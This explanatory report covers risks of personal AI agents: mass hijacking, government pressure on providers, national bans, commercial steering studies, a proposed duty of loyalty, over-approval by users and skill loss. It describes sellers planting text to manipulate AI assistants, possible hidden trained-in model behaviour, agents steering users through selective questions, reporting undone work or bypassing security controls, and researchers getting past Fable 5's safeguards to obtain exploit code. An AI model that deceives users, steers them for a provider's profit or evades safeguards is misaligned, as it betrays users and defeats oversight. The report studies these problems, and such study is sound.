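Sorting through 10,000 accounts would once have been too much work for a small group. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (September 2026) described a criminal who used a team of agents to compromise thousands of logins in that time. The logins did not come from personal agents, but the case suggests that the amount of work is no longer much of an obstacle.

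The attacker could not choose the victims. If all users are equally exposed, the chance that a particular minister is among the 10,000 is 0.1%. The attacker also could not read a classified network that no personal agent connects to, switch off a power station from a customer's account, or make payments that require the user's fingerprint. With a cloud service such as Muse, the attacker would also have little time, because the provider could stop all the agents at once. OpenClaw has no central off switch, because each copy runs on a machine that its user controls.

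This makes mass compromise more useful to some states than to others. According to Lawfare, countries that hack widely and accept a high risk of discovery, such as North Korea and China, are likely to adopt AI-powered campaigns first. An intelligence service targeting one well-guarded person would do better with a single careful operation.

The example assumes that the attack succeeds or fails independently for each agent. The number of hijacked agents would then have a standard deviation of about 100 and would almost certainly lie between 9,700 and 10,300. A poisoned update that has a 0.1% chance of getting past the provider's checks, and takes over every agent if it does, would also hijack 10,000 agents on average, but the actual number would be either zero or 10 million. A government that looks only at average success rates would treat these two dangers as equal, although it could cope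 with 10,000 hijacked agents and might not cope with 10 million.

### When the provider answers to another government

A foreign government may be able to get a user's data from the agent's provider without hijacking the agent. A provider that runs agents in its own cloud can hold the user's requests, the agent's memory and much of what the agent reads. If the law where the provider is based lets the government demand this data, the provider hands over a copy, while the agent works as before and the user sees no sign of it.

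The government could also require the provider to change what the agent does. The provider might add an instruction to leave certain news out of summaries, or to copy the travel plans of anyone who gets email from a defence ministry. If only 50 users in 10 million received the altered version, outsiders would have little chance of finding it. Hayum and colleagues note that an agent's output varies even with identical input and that nobody can trace its behaviour to particular lines of code. A suspicious omission could therefore just be a mistake.

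There is better evidence for the power to obtain data than for secret changes of behaviour, and no case of such a change to a personal agent appears to be public. The closest precedent came in June 2026, when Anthropic disabled its latest Mythos and Fable models on the orders of the Trump administration, which cited national security (Aldane, in *US forces Anthropic to shut down latest AI models*). The order was public and cut off the service rather than altering it, but it showed foreign customers that a government can decide what an AI company delivers.

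China has the same worry about American companies, which receive the data of OpenClaw users who choose their hosted models. Shiv Nadar University's *Raising a Lobster* says Beijing's deeper concern is that data may end up on foreign servers the Communist Party cannot reach.

Running the model on a home computer removes much of this risk. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, publishes the weights of its models (the numbers that determine how a model behaves), so anyone can run a copy without sending data to China. DeepSeek also cannot change that copy remotely. But it could have trained a hidden behaviour into the model before releasing it, and tests might not find it.

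### China's notices against OpenClaw

OpenClaw spread quickly in China in early 2026. On 6 March, Tencent's engineers in Shenzhen helped hundreds of people set it up. Four days later, CNCERT called its default security settings "extremely fragile" and said attackers who found a way in could easily take full control (Jiang (2026), in *China warns of security risks in popular AI agent OpenClaw*).

At about the same time, government agencies and state-owned companies, including the largest banks, received notices against installing OpenClaw on office devices. The Straits Times' *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies*, a Bloomberg report based on anonymous sources, says the notices differed. Some told staff to report existing installations so that their superiors could check and perhaps remove them. Others only required approval before use. Some employees could not install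 OpenClaw even on personal phones that used the company's network. One source said the ban also covered the families of military personnel. Other outlets have repeated that claim, but they cite the same Bloomberg report, so it still has only one anonymous source.

The reasons given to staff included leaks, accidental deletion of data and misuse of sensitive information, according to Futurism. On 17 March, the Ministry of State Security warned that attackers could use malicious add-ons to steal data, often more stealthily than with ordinary Trojans. It advised the public to treat the software as a "digital employee" with limited access. Under guidelines of 22 March, individuals should install it on a separate device or an isolated virtual machine rather than the computer they use for work.

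Meanwhile, local governments were offering companies incentives to build on the same software. Shenzhen's Longgang district proposed subsidies of up to 2 million yuan, about $289,000, for OpenClaw applications (Tom's Hardware's *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines*). Agencies in other cities, including Wuxi, offered multimillion-yuan support. ForkLog lists free computing power and cheap offices among the benefits for startups.

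China can support an industry that builds agents while keeping those agents away from state files, so the two policies conflict less than they seem to. But the subsidies also put more agents on the phones of officials' relatives and suppliers, where most of the notices do not apply.

China has since added general rules. On 8 May, three central bodies issued guidelines under which developers must be able to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour by agents, and users should keep the final say over decisions. A mandatory national safety standard for agents is also being prepared, according to Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’*.

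### The US order against DeepSeek

On 19 October 2026, the US Department of Homeland Security made public an order, already in force for months, that requires civilian federal agencies to remove DeepSeek products and stop buying them. DeepSeek is a supplier best known for its chatbot and models, but OpenClaw users can choose one of those models to run a personal agent. Most accounts, including MeriTalk's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI Products*, say that Markwayne Mullin, the Secretary of Homeland Security, signed the order on 24 July, though CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* gives 26 June.

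The order also covers other companies' products if they are built on DeepSeek's models. It leaves out national security systems, for which the Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence issue their own orders. Agencies can ask for an exception if, for example, removal would disrupt a critical task, and the secretary must review the order every year (ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026)). Some parts of government had acted earlier. A Pentagon IT agency blocked the chatbot in January 2025, and the Commerce Department, the Navy and three states have their own restrictions (Stan's *US orders civilian federal agencies to remove DeepSeek from their systems* (2026)).

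Mullin's main reason is the foreign control described above. DeepSeek stores data in China, where the government has wide powers to demand it, and what federal employees type could "produce actionable intelligence on U.S. persons and/or government programs". He gave no example of this happening in the published accounts. The argument is strong for DeepSeek's own app but weaker for an American product that runs the model on American servers, since nothing typed into it has to leave the country.

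For such products, Homeland Security relies on the claim that the models themselves may contain malware or other weaknesses. The department cited research that found critical flaws in DeepSeek's iPhone app, according to IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026). Flaws in an app are weak evidence of flaws in the model. A government that cannot test a model for hidden behaviour may still prefer not to use it, but as a precaution rather than a response to a known attack.

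### Rules for officials elsewhere

In March 2026, the US Senate approved the chatbots ChatGPT Enterprise, Gemini Chat and Copilot Chat for official work, but it still bans agents. Chen (2026) reports in *Senate AI Tools Approved With Agentic Systems Banned* that Senate policy prohibits tools that can independently reach internal drives, email or Teams chats. Because the rule depends on what a tool can do, the Senate does not have to update it each time a new agent appears.

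In February 2026 the European Parliament switched off built-in AI features, such as writing assistants and summaries, on the devices it issues to members and staff. Its IT department could not guarantee the security of data these features sent to the cloud. Members were also advised to consider similar precautions on private devices used for parliamentary work, according to InfoCom's *Περιορισμοί στη χρήση εργαλείων τεχνητής νοημοσύνης από ευρωβουλευτές* (2026). By July the Parliament was building its own platform, which gives members approved access to models from OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and Mistral (Stanciuc, *European Parliament builds its own AI platform for MEPs*, 2026).

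Sweden's government blocked ChatGPT and Claude in October over the risk that sensitive information would end up in them, according to Collins (2026) in *ChatGPT and Claude blocked by Swedish government over "problematic" security concerns*. ThaiCERT's *OpenClaw* reports that the Dutch data protection authority has warned organisations in general, rather than officials specifically, against using experimental agents such as OpenClaw in systems with sensitive data.

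### Where the bans stop

The procurement officer could follow all of these rules and still have her agent at home. The table shows, based on press accounts, how far four of the measures extend.

| Where the agent runs | China's OpenClaw notices | US DeepSeek order | US Senate policy | European Parliament |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official device | Ban, or approval first | Removal, with exempt systems | No agents with access to Senate data | Built-in AI features off |
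| Private phone on the office network | Ban for some staff | No rule | No rule unless it reaches Senate data | Advice only |
| Private phone elsewhere | Mostly no rule | No rule | No rule unless it reaches Senate data | Advice only |
| Relative's device | Reported ban for some military families | No rule | No rule | No rule |

The bans still keep agents away from work email and shared drives, which hold more secrets than a family calendar does. They also reduce the number of official computers that one bad add-on could reach. But they do little to prevent espionage through people's private lives, because the officer's travel plans reach her agent through her own accounts.

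A ban on installing software also works better against OpenClaw than against newer products. Muse runs in Meta's cloud, so an official can use it for work without installing anything on an office computer. If the ministry's email system lets outside services connect, she can link her work account to Muse from her own phone. To prevent this, the ministry has to block the connection in the email system.

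The order against DeepSeek has a similar gap. It does not cover privately owned computers, and Udinmwen (2026) adds in *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems* that products built on DeepSeek's models will be hard to track. An agency may not know which model a supplier's product uses, and the supplier can switch models in an update.

Rules for officials' devices also don't stop agents that access a government website from outside. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent, though not a personal one, opened non-public files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

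A government could extend its rules to people in sensitive posts, wherever they use their agents. It might ask them to keep official travel out of private calendars, to deny agents access to the mailbox they use with colleagues, and to report a suspected hijacking without fear of punishment. An approved work agent, like the European Parliament's platform, would reduce the temptation to use a private one. All of this relies on trust, because although a ministry can inspect a work laptop, checking the phone of an officer's husband would mean searching the property of someone it does not employ.

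## How sellers and providers steer an agent's choices

A personal agent can serve its user badly even if nobody has hijacked it and it stays within its permissions. Sellers write the listings it reads, and its provider decides which model it runs on, which shops it can reach and what it asks the user. Sellers and providers can both steer its choices without breaking a security rule, so filters against prompt injection and bans on using agents on office devices don't prevent this.

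### What agents respond to in a listing

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah, Besbes and colleagues built a mock online shop, ACES, to find out what makes an agent pick one product over another. They showed the agent eight Amazon listings in two rows of four and asked it to choose a good product for a typical person. Between trials they shuffled the positions and changed prices, ratings and review counts. They also put tags such as "Sponsored" on products at random, so that they could measure the effect of the tag itself. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on eight kinds of product, from toothpaste to washing machines.

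All three models favoured products in the top row, but they favoured different columns. Claude Sonnet 4 was about five times as likely to choose a product when it was in the middle of the top row as when it was in the bottom right corner. Telling the models to ignore position hardly reduced the bias, which remained when they received a plain list of data instead of a web page.

The table shows how three other changes affected the selection rate of a product that an agent would otherwise choose 10% of the time. "Overall Pick" is an endorsement from the shopping platform.

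| Change to the listing | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" tag | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| Rating 0.1 stars higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| "Overall Pick" tag | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |

These percentages come from a logit model, in which each feature raises or lowers a product's score, and a higher score means a higher chance of selection. The model can also be used to estimate each feature's value in money. For Claude Sonnet 4, the Overall Pick tag has a weight of 1.060 and the logarithm of the price has a weight of −1.623. A seller that gains the tag could therefore raise its price by about 92%, a factor of e^(1.060/1.623) ≈ 1.92, and sell as much as before. The equivalent increase is 65% for GPT-4.1 and 138% for Gemini. Because the platform decides which products get the tag, agents that favor tagged products give the platform a good deal of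 power over sellers.

Sellers can also tune their product descriptions. Allouah and colleagues gave an AI model the sales figures for all eight products and asked it to rewrite one description without inventing features. In three-quarters of cases, the new description made no significant difference. In the rest, the effect was sometimes large. For example, Gemini chose one iPhone cover 23.6 percentage points more often. The model made only one attempt, but a real seller could keep trying until something worked.

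### The price of a sentence

Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured the effect of a product's wording in money. They showed a model two matched products, such as two pairs of headphones, and added a sentence like "Chosen by over 1,000 customers" to one of them. They then raised that product's price in steps until the model chose it only half the time, and took the price premium at that point as the sentence's value.

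Six of the sentences and framings tested could offset price increases ranging from 1.6% to 21.4%, though they looked equally strong at equal prices, where the model chose the listing with each one at least 95% of the time. With the strongest, a seller could charge about $121 for $100 headphones before the model became as likely to choose the plain listing at $100.

A model that favors a product because its listing says thousands of people bought it may be behaving sensibly, since that product may well be better. Buecheler and colleagues therefore also tested wording that adds no information. One product's listing stated that 9 out of 10 buyers keep it, and the other's that 1 out of 10 returns it. These statements are equivalent, yet the first produced one of the largest premiums. The tests used older models, with GPT-4o as the reference, and only six pairs of products in each category, so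 the exact premiums may not hold elsewhere.

People are also swayed by good wording and top positions, and ACES found that agents were about as sensitive to price as human shoppers. Agents may resist some tricks better than people do. They were less likely to choose sponsored products, and warnings that only a few items were left either had little effect or made them less likely to choose the product. But a seller who finds wording that works on one model can use it on every agent that runs on that model. Buecheler and colleagues cite experiments in which sellers planted text to make AI search assistants promote them and discredit their rivals. As more sellers did this, the assistants recommended all the products less often.

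### Why a fast reply can beat a good offer

Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulates a market in which both customers and businesses have agents. The customers' agents search for a restaurant or contractor, exchange messages with the businesses' agents, receive offers and pay. One invented customer wants crispy flautas at a place with outdoor seating and live music. The customer gets full value if the restaurant meets every requirement and none otherwise, and the agent's score is that value minus the price. The larger markets have 100 customers and 300 businesses.

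The agents mostly took the first offer they received. First offers won 60% to 100% of the time, and third offers almost never won. Bansal and colleagues put the advantage of being first at 10 to 30 times, though it was only 4.5 times when GPT-4.1 hired contractors. A restaurant in this kind of market gains more from responding quickly than from improving its food or lowering its prices.

More choice also made customers worse off. When agents saw 100 search results instead of three, the customers' total benefit fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most of the models contacted only a few businesses however many they saw. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result when the search tool returned the three best matches.

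Some businesses in the experiment lied about themselves, for instance by claiming a Michelin listing or 50,000 satisfied customers. These lies had almost no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but GPT-4o and two small open models paid more to the businesses that told them.

### What has changed with newer models

Stronger models no longer simply pick the first option in a short list. *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) tested 28 models on choices between real New York hotels, repeating each choice with the order reversed. Five models, all small, picked the first hotel at least 88% of the time. The other 23, including GPT-5.4, took account of what the hotels offered.

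The models still chose differently. Given the same pairs of hotels, GPT-5.4 booked rooms at an average of $247 a night and Phi-4 Mini, a small Microsoft model, at $393. Models from the same company also differed. For one more point on the ten-point review scale, the full GPT-5.4 would pay an extra $107 a night and its smallest version an extra $500. The dollar amounts depend on how the test presents the hotels, but the models' ranking depends on this less. If a provider moves its users to a smaller model to save money, the users' hotel bills may rise even if nobody planned it.

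Order still matters when the agent searches for information itself. In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, Xiao and Yu (2026) asked ten models questions about invented facts. The first page of search results had one document that supported the right answer and one that supported a wrong answer, and they swapped the order of the two. The agents could search or open a document three times in all. With the misleading document first, Claude Opus 5 adopted the wrong answer 26 percentage points more often than with it second, and GPT-5.6 Sol 45.5 points more often. When the models received all the documents in full, order made no detectable difference for nine of the ten.

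When the misleading document came first, Opus 5 never adopted the wrong answer in the 58 trials in which it opened the right document, but it did in 43% of the 142 trials in which it didn't open it. GPT-5.6 Sol usually opened the right document and still adopted the wrong answer 69% of the time. The test used factual questions rather than purchases, and its limit of three actions was tight. But personal agents also find products by searching, so a place at the top of the results is probably still valuable to sellers.

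Nobody appears to have repeated the reply-speed test on 2026 models. None of these studies tested Muse or Dots as sold, and the providers could instruct these agents to compare several offers before buying.

### When the other side has the better agent

A company's agent may run on a stronger model than the user's agent and have more information about the deal. Suppose a user's agent tries to lower a $75 internet bill by negotiating with the internet company's agent. The company's agent has data on the lowest price it may offer and how many customers carry out their threats to leave. The user's agent has a few bills and some rival offers. If it settles for $10 off when a better negotiator would have got $15, the user sees a $10 saving and has no reason to complain. This makes a weak agent's losses harder to notice than a wrong purchase.

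Research suggests that such losses are plausible. *Can LLM Agents Price Competitively?* (2026) reports that Zhu and colleagues' *Automated but Risky Game* (2025) documents overspending and anomalous purchases when language models deal with each other. In simulated bargaining cited by Buecheler and colleagues, sellers' agents got higher prices when instructed to anchor, or open with a figure that pulls later offers towards it. In Magentic Marketplace, the open model Qwen3-14b sometimes stopped before paying and sometimes bought far too much without any criteria.

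If providers keep their best models for subscribers, people who can't afford a subscription will have weaker agents and get worse deals. A user could partly make up for a weaker agent by setting a firm limit, such as "don't accept less than $15 off", which leaves the agent less to decide. But this only works if the user knows what a good deal looks like, and people often use an agent because they don't.

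### How the provider makes money

Mark Zuckerberg has said that Meta plans to fund Muse by taking a cut of transactions, according to *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026). Basic use of Muse is free, so shoppers or sellers would cover the cost through those transactions, whereas Dots users pay a subscription.

A provider that takes a percentage of each purchase earns more when the user spends more. At 2%, it would earn $4.94 from a $247 hotel room, $7.86 from a $393 room, and nothing if the agent advised the user to stay with a friend. The agent could come to favour expensive rooms without anyone instructing it to. The company could test two versions and keep the one that brings in more money, without ever finding out that it did so by choosing more expensive hotels.

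There appears to be no public evidence that Muse does this, and Meta has a reason to avoid it, since users who keep overpaying may leave. A subscription removes the provider's direct reward for each purchase, but the provider can still accept money from advertisers or sellers.

Partnerships and default settings can have a similar effect. An agent that can book through only one restaurant service will tend to leave out restaurants that don't use it, even if nobody pays for the preference. Amazon has both a shop and a shopping agent, Alexa for Shopping, which uses the customer's purchase history. An older Amazon feature, Buy for Me, can buy from other shops' websites without the user leaving the Amazon app. *Designing Loyalty*, a Stanford University policy brief (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026), points out that Amazon does not tell users how the agent weighs Amazon's own products against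 the alternatives.

### Steering with a question

A provider can also influence a purchase through the questions its agent asks the user before comparing any products. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (Li, 2026) gives an example with two pairs of headphones. The sponsored pair is more comfortable, the rival costs less and has a different strength, and their batteries are equally good. The agent asks, "Which matters more, wearing comfort or battery life?" A user who cares most about the rival's strength, but more about comfort than battery life, truthfully answers "comfort", and the agent then recommends the sponsored pair.

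Li tested this with simulated users whose preferences were fixed in advance. The same language model asked the question and made the choice, but it kept no memory between the two steps and did not know who the sponsor was when it chose. The sponsored product won 40% of the time with neutral questions and 70% of the time when the model was told to leave the rival's strength out of its question. The choice became worse for the user in 12 of 40 cases and better in none. An AI judge reviewed 20 of these conversations and found every recommendation consistent with what the user had said.

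In this small experiment, steering required a deliberate instruction. Just telling the model that the platform would benefit from one product, while asking it to stay helpful, had no effect. The experiment used artificial products and no human users, so it shows that the method can work but not that any company uses it.

There is better evidence that advertising within a conversation works on real people. Li describes two experiments by Salvi and co-authors, with 2,012 participants, in which people chose sponsored eBooks substantially more often when an AI actively promoted them than when they had ordinary placement in search results. Participants could then keep the book or take a dollar, and the two groups did not differ significantly in which they chose, so the experiments did not find that the AI's promotion left people less satisfied.

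### Walmart's 40%

Walmart's shopping agent, Sparky, raised the average basket size by almost 40% compared with normal browsing, the consumer protection expert Lindsay Owens told CBS News. She sees this as a sign that some agents may be trying to get users to spend more. Sparky belongs to the retailer, so it has a clearer conflict of interest than Muse.

The comparison does not show that Sparky caused the difference, because people choose whether to use it. Suppose shoppers come either for a weekly shop of $100 or for a smaller one of $50, and Sparky has no effect on what they buy. If 68% of Sparky's users and 20% of other shoppers are doing the weekly shop, Sparky's users spend an average of $84 and the others $60. Sparky's users then spend 40% more because people with long lists find it more useful.

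Even if Sparky increases spending, it may do so by reminding people of things they need, which could save them another trip. Walmart could test this by offering Sparky to a random half of its customers and comparing how much each group spent over several months, how much they returned, and what they paid for the same kinds of goods. If the group with Sparky bought more expensive versions and returned more of them, that would be good evidence of steering.

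### News, letters and candidates

An agent that picks the morning's news, drafts a letter to a politician or summarises the candidates in a local election makes many of the same decisions as a shopping agent. It decides what to read, when to stop and what to put first. The shopping experiments suggest how it could influence a voter without saying anything false. It may give too much weight to whichever campaign ranks highest in the search results. It can describe the same councillor's attendance record as 90% of meetings attended or 10% missed. It can also ask whether the voter cares more about schools or parks without mentioning rents.

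Small effects can matter when an agent has many users. Suppose 2 million voters use the same agent to compare two candidates, and its summaries move one in 200 of them from one candidate to the other. Those 10,000 voters change the margin by 20,000, because one candidate loses each vote and the other gains it. Few of them would have reason to think the agent had influenced them. This could happen without the provider intending it, since a model can have a political lean that nobody noticed in testing.

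Salvi's experiments are only a rough guide to how much a personal agent could influence its user. The choice of an eBook is easier to influence than a vote for a party someone has supported for twenty years, and the AI in those experiments was used to persuade people, which is not normally the purpose of an agent that summarises candidates. But a personal agent may work for the same person for months and have access to emails showing that her rent has just gone up. It also often reads on her behalf, so she may never see an article that would have changed her mind.

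### The proposed duty of loyalty

Lawyers and doctors already have to put their clients' and patients' interests before their own. Genasci Smith and colleagues want the companies that develop and run AI agents to have a similar duty of loyalty. The duty would fall on the companies because software is not a legal person and has no money to pay damages. It would have at least four parts:

- The company must disclose referral fees, revenue sharing and other commercial ties that could influence the agent.
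- It must not steer users towards its own products or partners in ways that materially harm their interests.
- It may use data from the agent's work only to carry out the user's instructions, unless the user gives informed consent to something else.
- It must get the user's consent before certain high-stakes actions, for example in financial services.

The third part rules out some conduct that doesn't harm the user. A lawyer who trades shares on a client's information breaks the duty of loyalty even if the client loses nothing. By the same logic, a company could not study its users' purchases to learn about its competitors, even if each user got a good deal.

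The duty would cover only what the user has delegated, and it would start in fields such as finance and healthcare, where similar duties already exist. An agent that buys headphones might therefore not be covered at first. US senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act would ban agents from benefiting themselves "to the detriment of the user". It was still a discussion draft in August 2026.

### Can anyone check it?

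Most users could not tell if a company broke this duty. Genasci Smith and colleagues accept that users cannot see steering and that it usually costs each person little, so few would sue. Even a complete record of the conversation may not show whether the company broke the duty. In Li's headphones example, two users with opposite preferences can give the same answer and get the same recommendation, which is right for one and wrong for the other.

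An agent can also look disloyal when it isn't. Kireyev found that GPT-5.4 prefers Wyndham hotels to similar independent ones, even after controlling for neighbourhood. The preference may come from the model's training data, and nothing suggests that Wyndham paid for it. Across the 23 models that took account of what the hotels offered, brand preferences had no detectable connection with the model's developer.

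Disclosing payments avoids some of this difficulty, because an inspector can compare what a company discloses with its contracts and accounts without judging any recommendation. Disclosure helps users less, because someone who learns that the agent earns commissions still doesn't know which hotels it passed over, and may have no better agent to switch to.

An auditor with access to the agent could test it more directly with the method from Li's experiment, keeping the user and the products the same and changing only which seller pays the commission. A loyal agent should make the same choice either way, apart from random variation. A preference for Wyndham that has nothing to do with commission would not distort the result, because it would appear in both runs. But the auditor needs the provider's help, or a regulator's powers, to change who pays.

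Consumer groups can do some testing from outside by setting up accounts for invented users, writing down what each one wants before the agent asks anything, and checking whether it finds the best product. They would then know the user's preferences, which an auditor of real conversations does not. Weaker steering takes more tests to detect. At the usual 5% significance level and 80% power, detecting a jump in sponsored choices from 40% to 70%, as in Li's experiment, would take about 40 tests with the suspected agent and 40 with a neutral one. A rise from 40% to 45% would take about 1,500 with each. A provider might also recognise the test accounts and treat them better.

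The results go out of date quickly. In ACES, an update to Gemini 2.5 Flash switched the model's preference from the bottom row to the top row. Allouah and colleagues suggest public dashboards that show how strongly each release of an agent responds to position, price, ratings and endorsements. The dashboards would make it easier to spot a sudden change that suits the provider, but they would not prove why it happened.

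Users can protect themselves a little by stating their priorities up front. When the agents in ACES had instructions to ignore position and prioritize price, they gave more weight to price and less to the Overall Pick tag, but some position bias remained.

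## Dependence on agents and on the companies that run them

A user who states her priorities still has to notice when her agent ignores them. This takes attention and some knowledge of the task, and she may lose both as she gets used to delegating. Even a careful user relies on a company that can change its prices or withdraw a model overnight. Millions of other people rely on the same company, so their agents may go wrong at the same time as hers.

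### Approving without checking

For *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), Mittal, Neville and colleagues collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit forums and found 4,367 in which an agent had handled a task in a way its user did not expect. They sorted the failures into 23 types, such as ignoring an instruction or reporting work it had not done. They then asked 73 experienced users to read short scenarios and rate five types each. Users tended to expect the more serious types to be harder to notice (the rank correlation between seriousness and ease of noticing was −0.61). They rated bypassing a security control 4.2 out of 5 for seriousness.

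These ratings are opinions about scenarios, and nobody tested what the participants would notice. The forums mostly discuss coding, and 45% of the participants were software engineers. The survey may also understate hidden failures, because people can't report failures they missed.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that people become worse at supervising an agent as they use it. As the agent takes over routine work, its user practises less and spends more time watching a process that rarely needs her. Her attention drifts, and she is badly prepared to step in when something unusual happens. Lisanne Bainbridge described this "irony of automation" in 1983. Mitchell and colleagues add a possible feedback loop in which a provider treats quick approvals as a sign of success and trains its model on them, and the model may then learn to write confident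 summaries that are easy to skim. This loop is a conjecture, and the position paper reports no new experiment.

The evidence on approval habits is better. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of its permission prompts. That figure alone is weak evidence, since most of the commands are probably safe. So Anthropic had a research vendor give 1,053 paid testers a coding task and replace one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

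An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers refused only six that it let through, so using both would have raised the number blocked from 937 to 943. The testers had none of their own code at risk, and Anthropic published the results to justify replacing most prompts with its own check. The check became the default in its coding agent in August, and in October the company announced the same change for most Claude apps. Users of those apps will depend on Anthropic both to do the work and to check it.

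*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) is the closest test of everyday tasks. Its 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated agent through a day of email and travel tasks. Seven of the agent's 18 actions were overreach, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. One group was asked to approve each action. In another, a model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the user. The last group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information.

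| Who decides | Prompts per person | Overreach approved when the agent asked | Overreach blocked in all |
|---|---|---|---|
| User approves each action | 18.0 | 40% | 60% |
| Model refers some actions to the user | 10.0 | 46% | 54% |
| User's own standing rules | 10.9 | 67% | 40% |

The rules did worst because most of them left the decision to the participants, who chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules and then usually said yes when asked. The comparison is less reliable because Yan assigned the later recruits only to the group with rules. One of the seven actions was a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which nearly everyone approved and many people would welcome. Without it, the approval rates fall to 32%, 40% and 61%. Participants in all three groups said they felt in control.

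In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a survey of 289 US adults, respondents often accepted AI doing much of a task if a human kept oversight or the final decision. But *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) reports that how closely software practitioners watch an agent also depends on time and fatigue. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users of Anthropic's coding agent let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and that this share rises with experience.

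People might review an agent's actions more carefully if it asked for approval less often and covered more in each request. Users of Anthropic's coding agent reject 39% of the plans it presents and 3% of its permission requests. Part of this difference is because a plan gives people more to disagree with, but reviewing the whole plan for handling an internet bill may still give users a better check on the agent than answering ten requests to open a PDF.

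### Losing the skill or the knowledge

Most of the measured evidence of skill loss comes from studies of chat assistants and medical software. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised trials with 1,222 people. In the first, participants solved fraction problems with or without a chatbot that already had the answers. The researchers then removed the chatbot without warning and gave everyone three more problems. People who had used the chatbot solved 57% of them, compared with 74% for the control group.

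That comparison was flawed because the researchers excluded people who solved too few of the early problems, and weak participants with a chatbot could pass that test by copying answers. In a second trial, which screened people with a pretest taken without AI, the gap shrank to 71% against 77%. Participants who said they had mainly asked for answers scored 65%, while those who had asked for hints scored 76%, though people chose for themselves how to use the chatbot. The trials lasted about 15 minutes, so they show what happens right after the help disappears but not what happens after a year.

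Other experiments have had mixed results. In a trial by Shen and Tamkin, summarised in *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), 52 software developers learned something new, some of them with AI. Those who used AI scored 17% lower on a later test without it. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who asked a simulated assistant for help with logic puzzles did worse once it was gone. But *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), also a randomised experiment, found no such harm, and less educated participants did slightly better afterwards if they had had access to AI. Its follow-up questions were about the task people had just done, whereas Liu and colleagues set new problems. An assistant may help people understand the task they are working on without teaching them to solve new problems.

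In the best-known field study, experienced doctors' detection rate in colonoscopies done without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after their hospitals introduced AI that helps find growths. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists reasons to doubt this result: the study covered only 19 doctors, the patients examined before and after the introduction differed, and other measures of detection did not clearly decline.

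Evidence of dependence on agents themselves is mainly testimony. A programmer interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) said "my coding skills are getting rusty because I generate everything from AI". Another gave the agent a prompt, did something else and came back only to inspect the result.

With a personal agent, forgotten facts may matter more than lost skills. Few people need to be good at disputing internet bills, but after three years of delegation, a user may not know which company supplies her internet, when the contract ends or which account pays for it. If the agent fails when her landlord demands proof of payment, she has to reconstruct all this from old emails. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people regularly do their tasks without AI, and that organisations plant known errors to test whether supervisors catch them. Private users would have to do such exercises in their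 own time, with no employer to require them.

### People who already depend on others

Many people already rely on others to handle their affairs. A blind man may ask his brother to read his bank letters, and an elderly woman may wait for her daughter's weekend visit to renew a prescription online. If an agent can do these things, the man can keep his balance private from his brother and the woman doesn't have to wait. Be My Eyes, an app that connects blind people with sighted volunteers by video, added AI descriptions of images in 2023, so its users can read a label without asking a stranger. This meets the same need, although the app only describes things and doesn't act for its users.

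An overburdened person may gain as much from an agent. Without one, someone with two jobs and a sick parent may never file a claim for benefits, so it makes little sense to compare the agent's imperfect claim with one filed by a patient person who reads every page.

Disabled and elderly users have the most to lose when an agent fails. Someone who can't read a form can't easily check what the agent wrote on it, and a relative who used to help may have moved away by the time the service breaks down. A relative who sets up the agent may also control its permissions, and through them the user's money. The benefits and dangers are both plausible, but no published trial appears to have measured whether personal agents make these users more independent overall. The arguments for keeping a human helper reachable and against banning agents outright are both strongest for these users.

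### Nineteen days without Fable 5

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic launched its Claude Fable 5 model, the US government ordered the company to cut off access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the country. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched off Fable 5 and the related but less restricted Mythos 5 for everyone. Its other models kept working.

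Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) attributes the export controls to a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic says weaker models could do the same. According to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, the Commerce Department lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to security commitments. Access resumed on 1 July.

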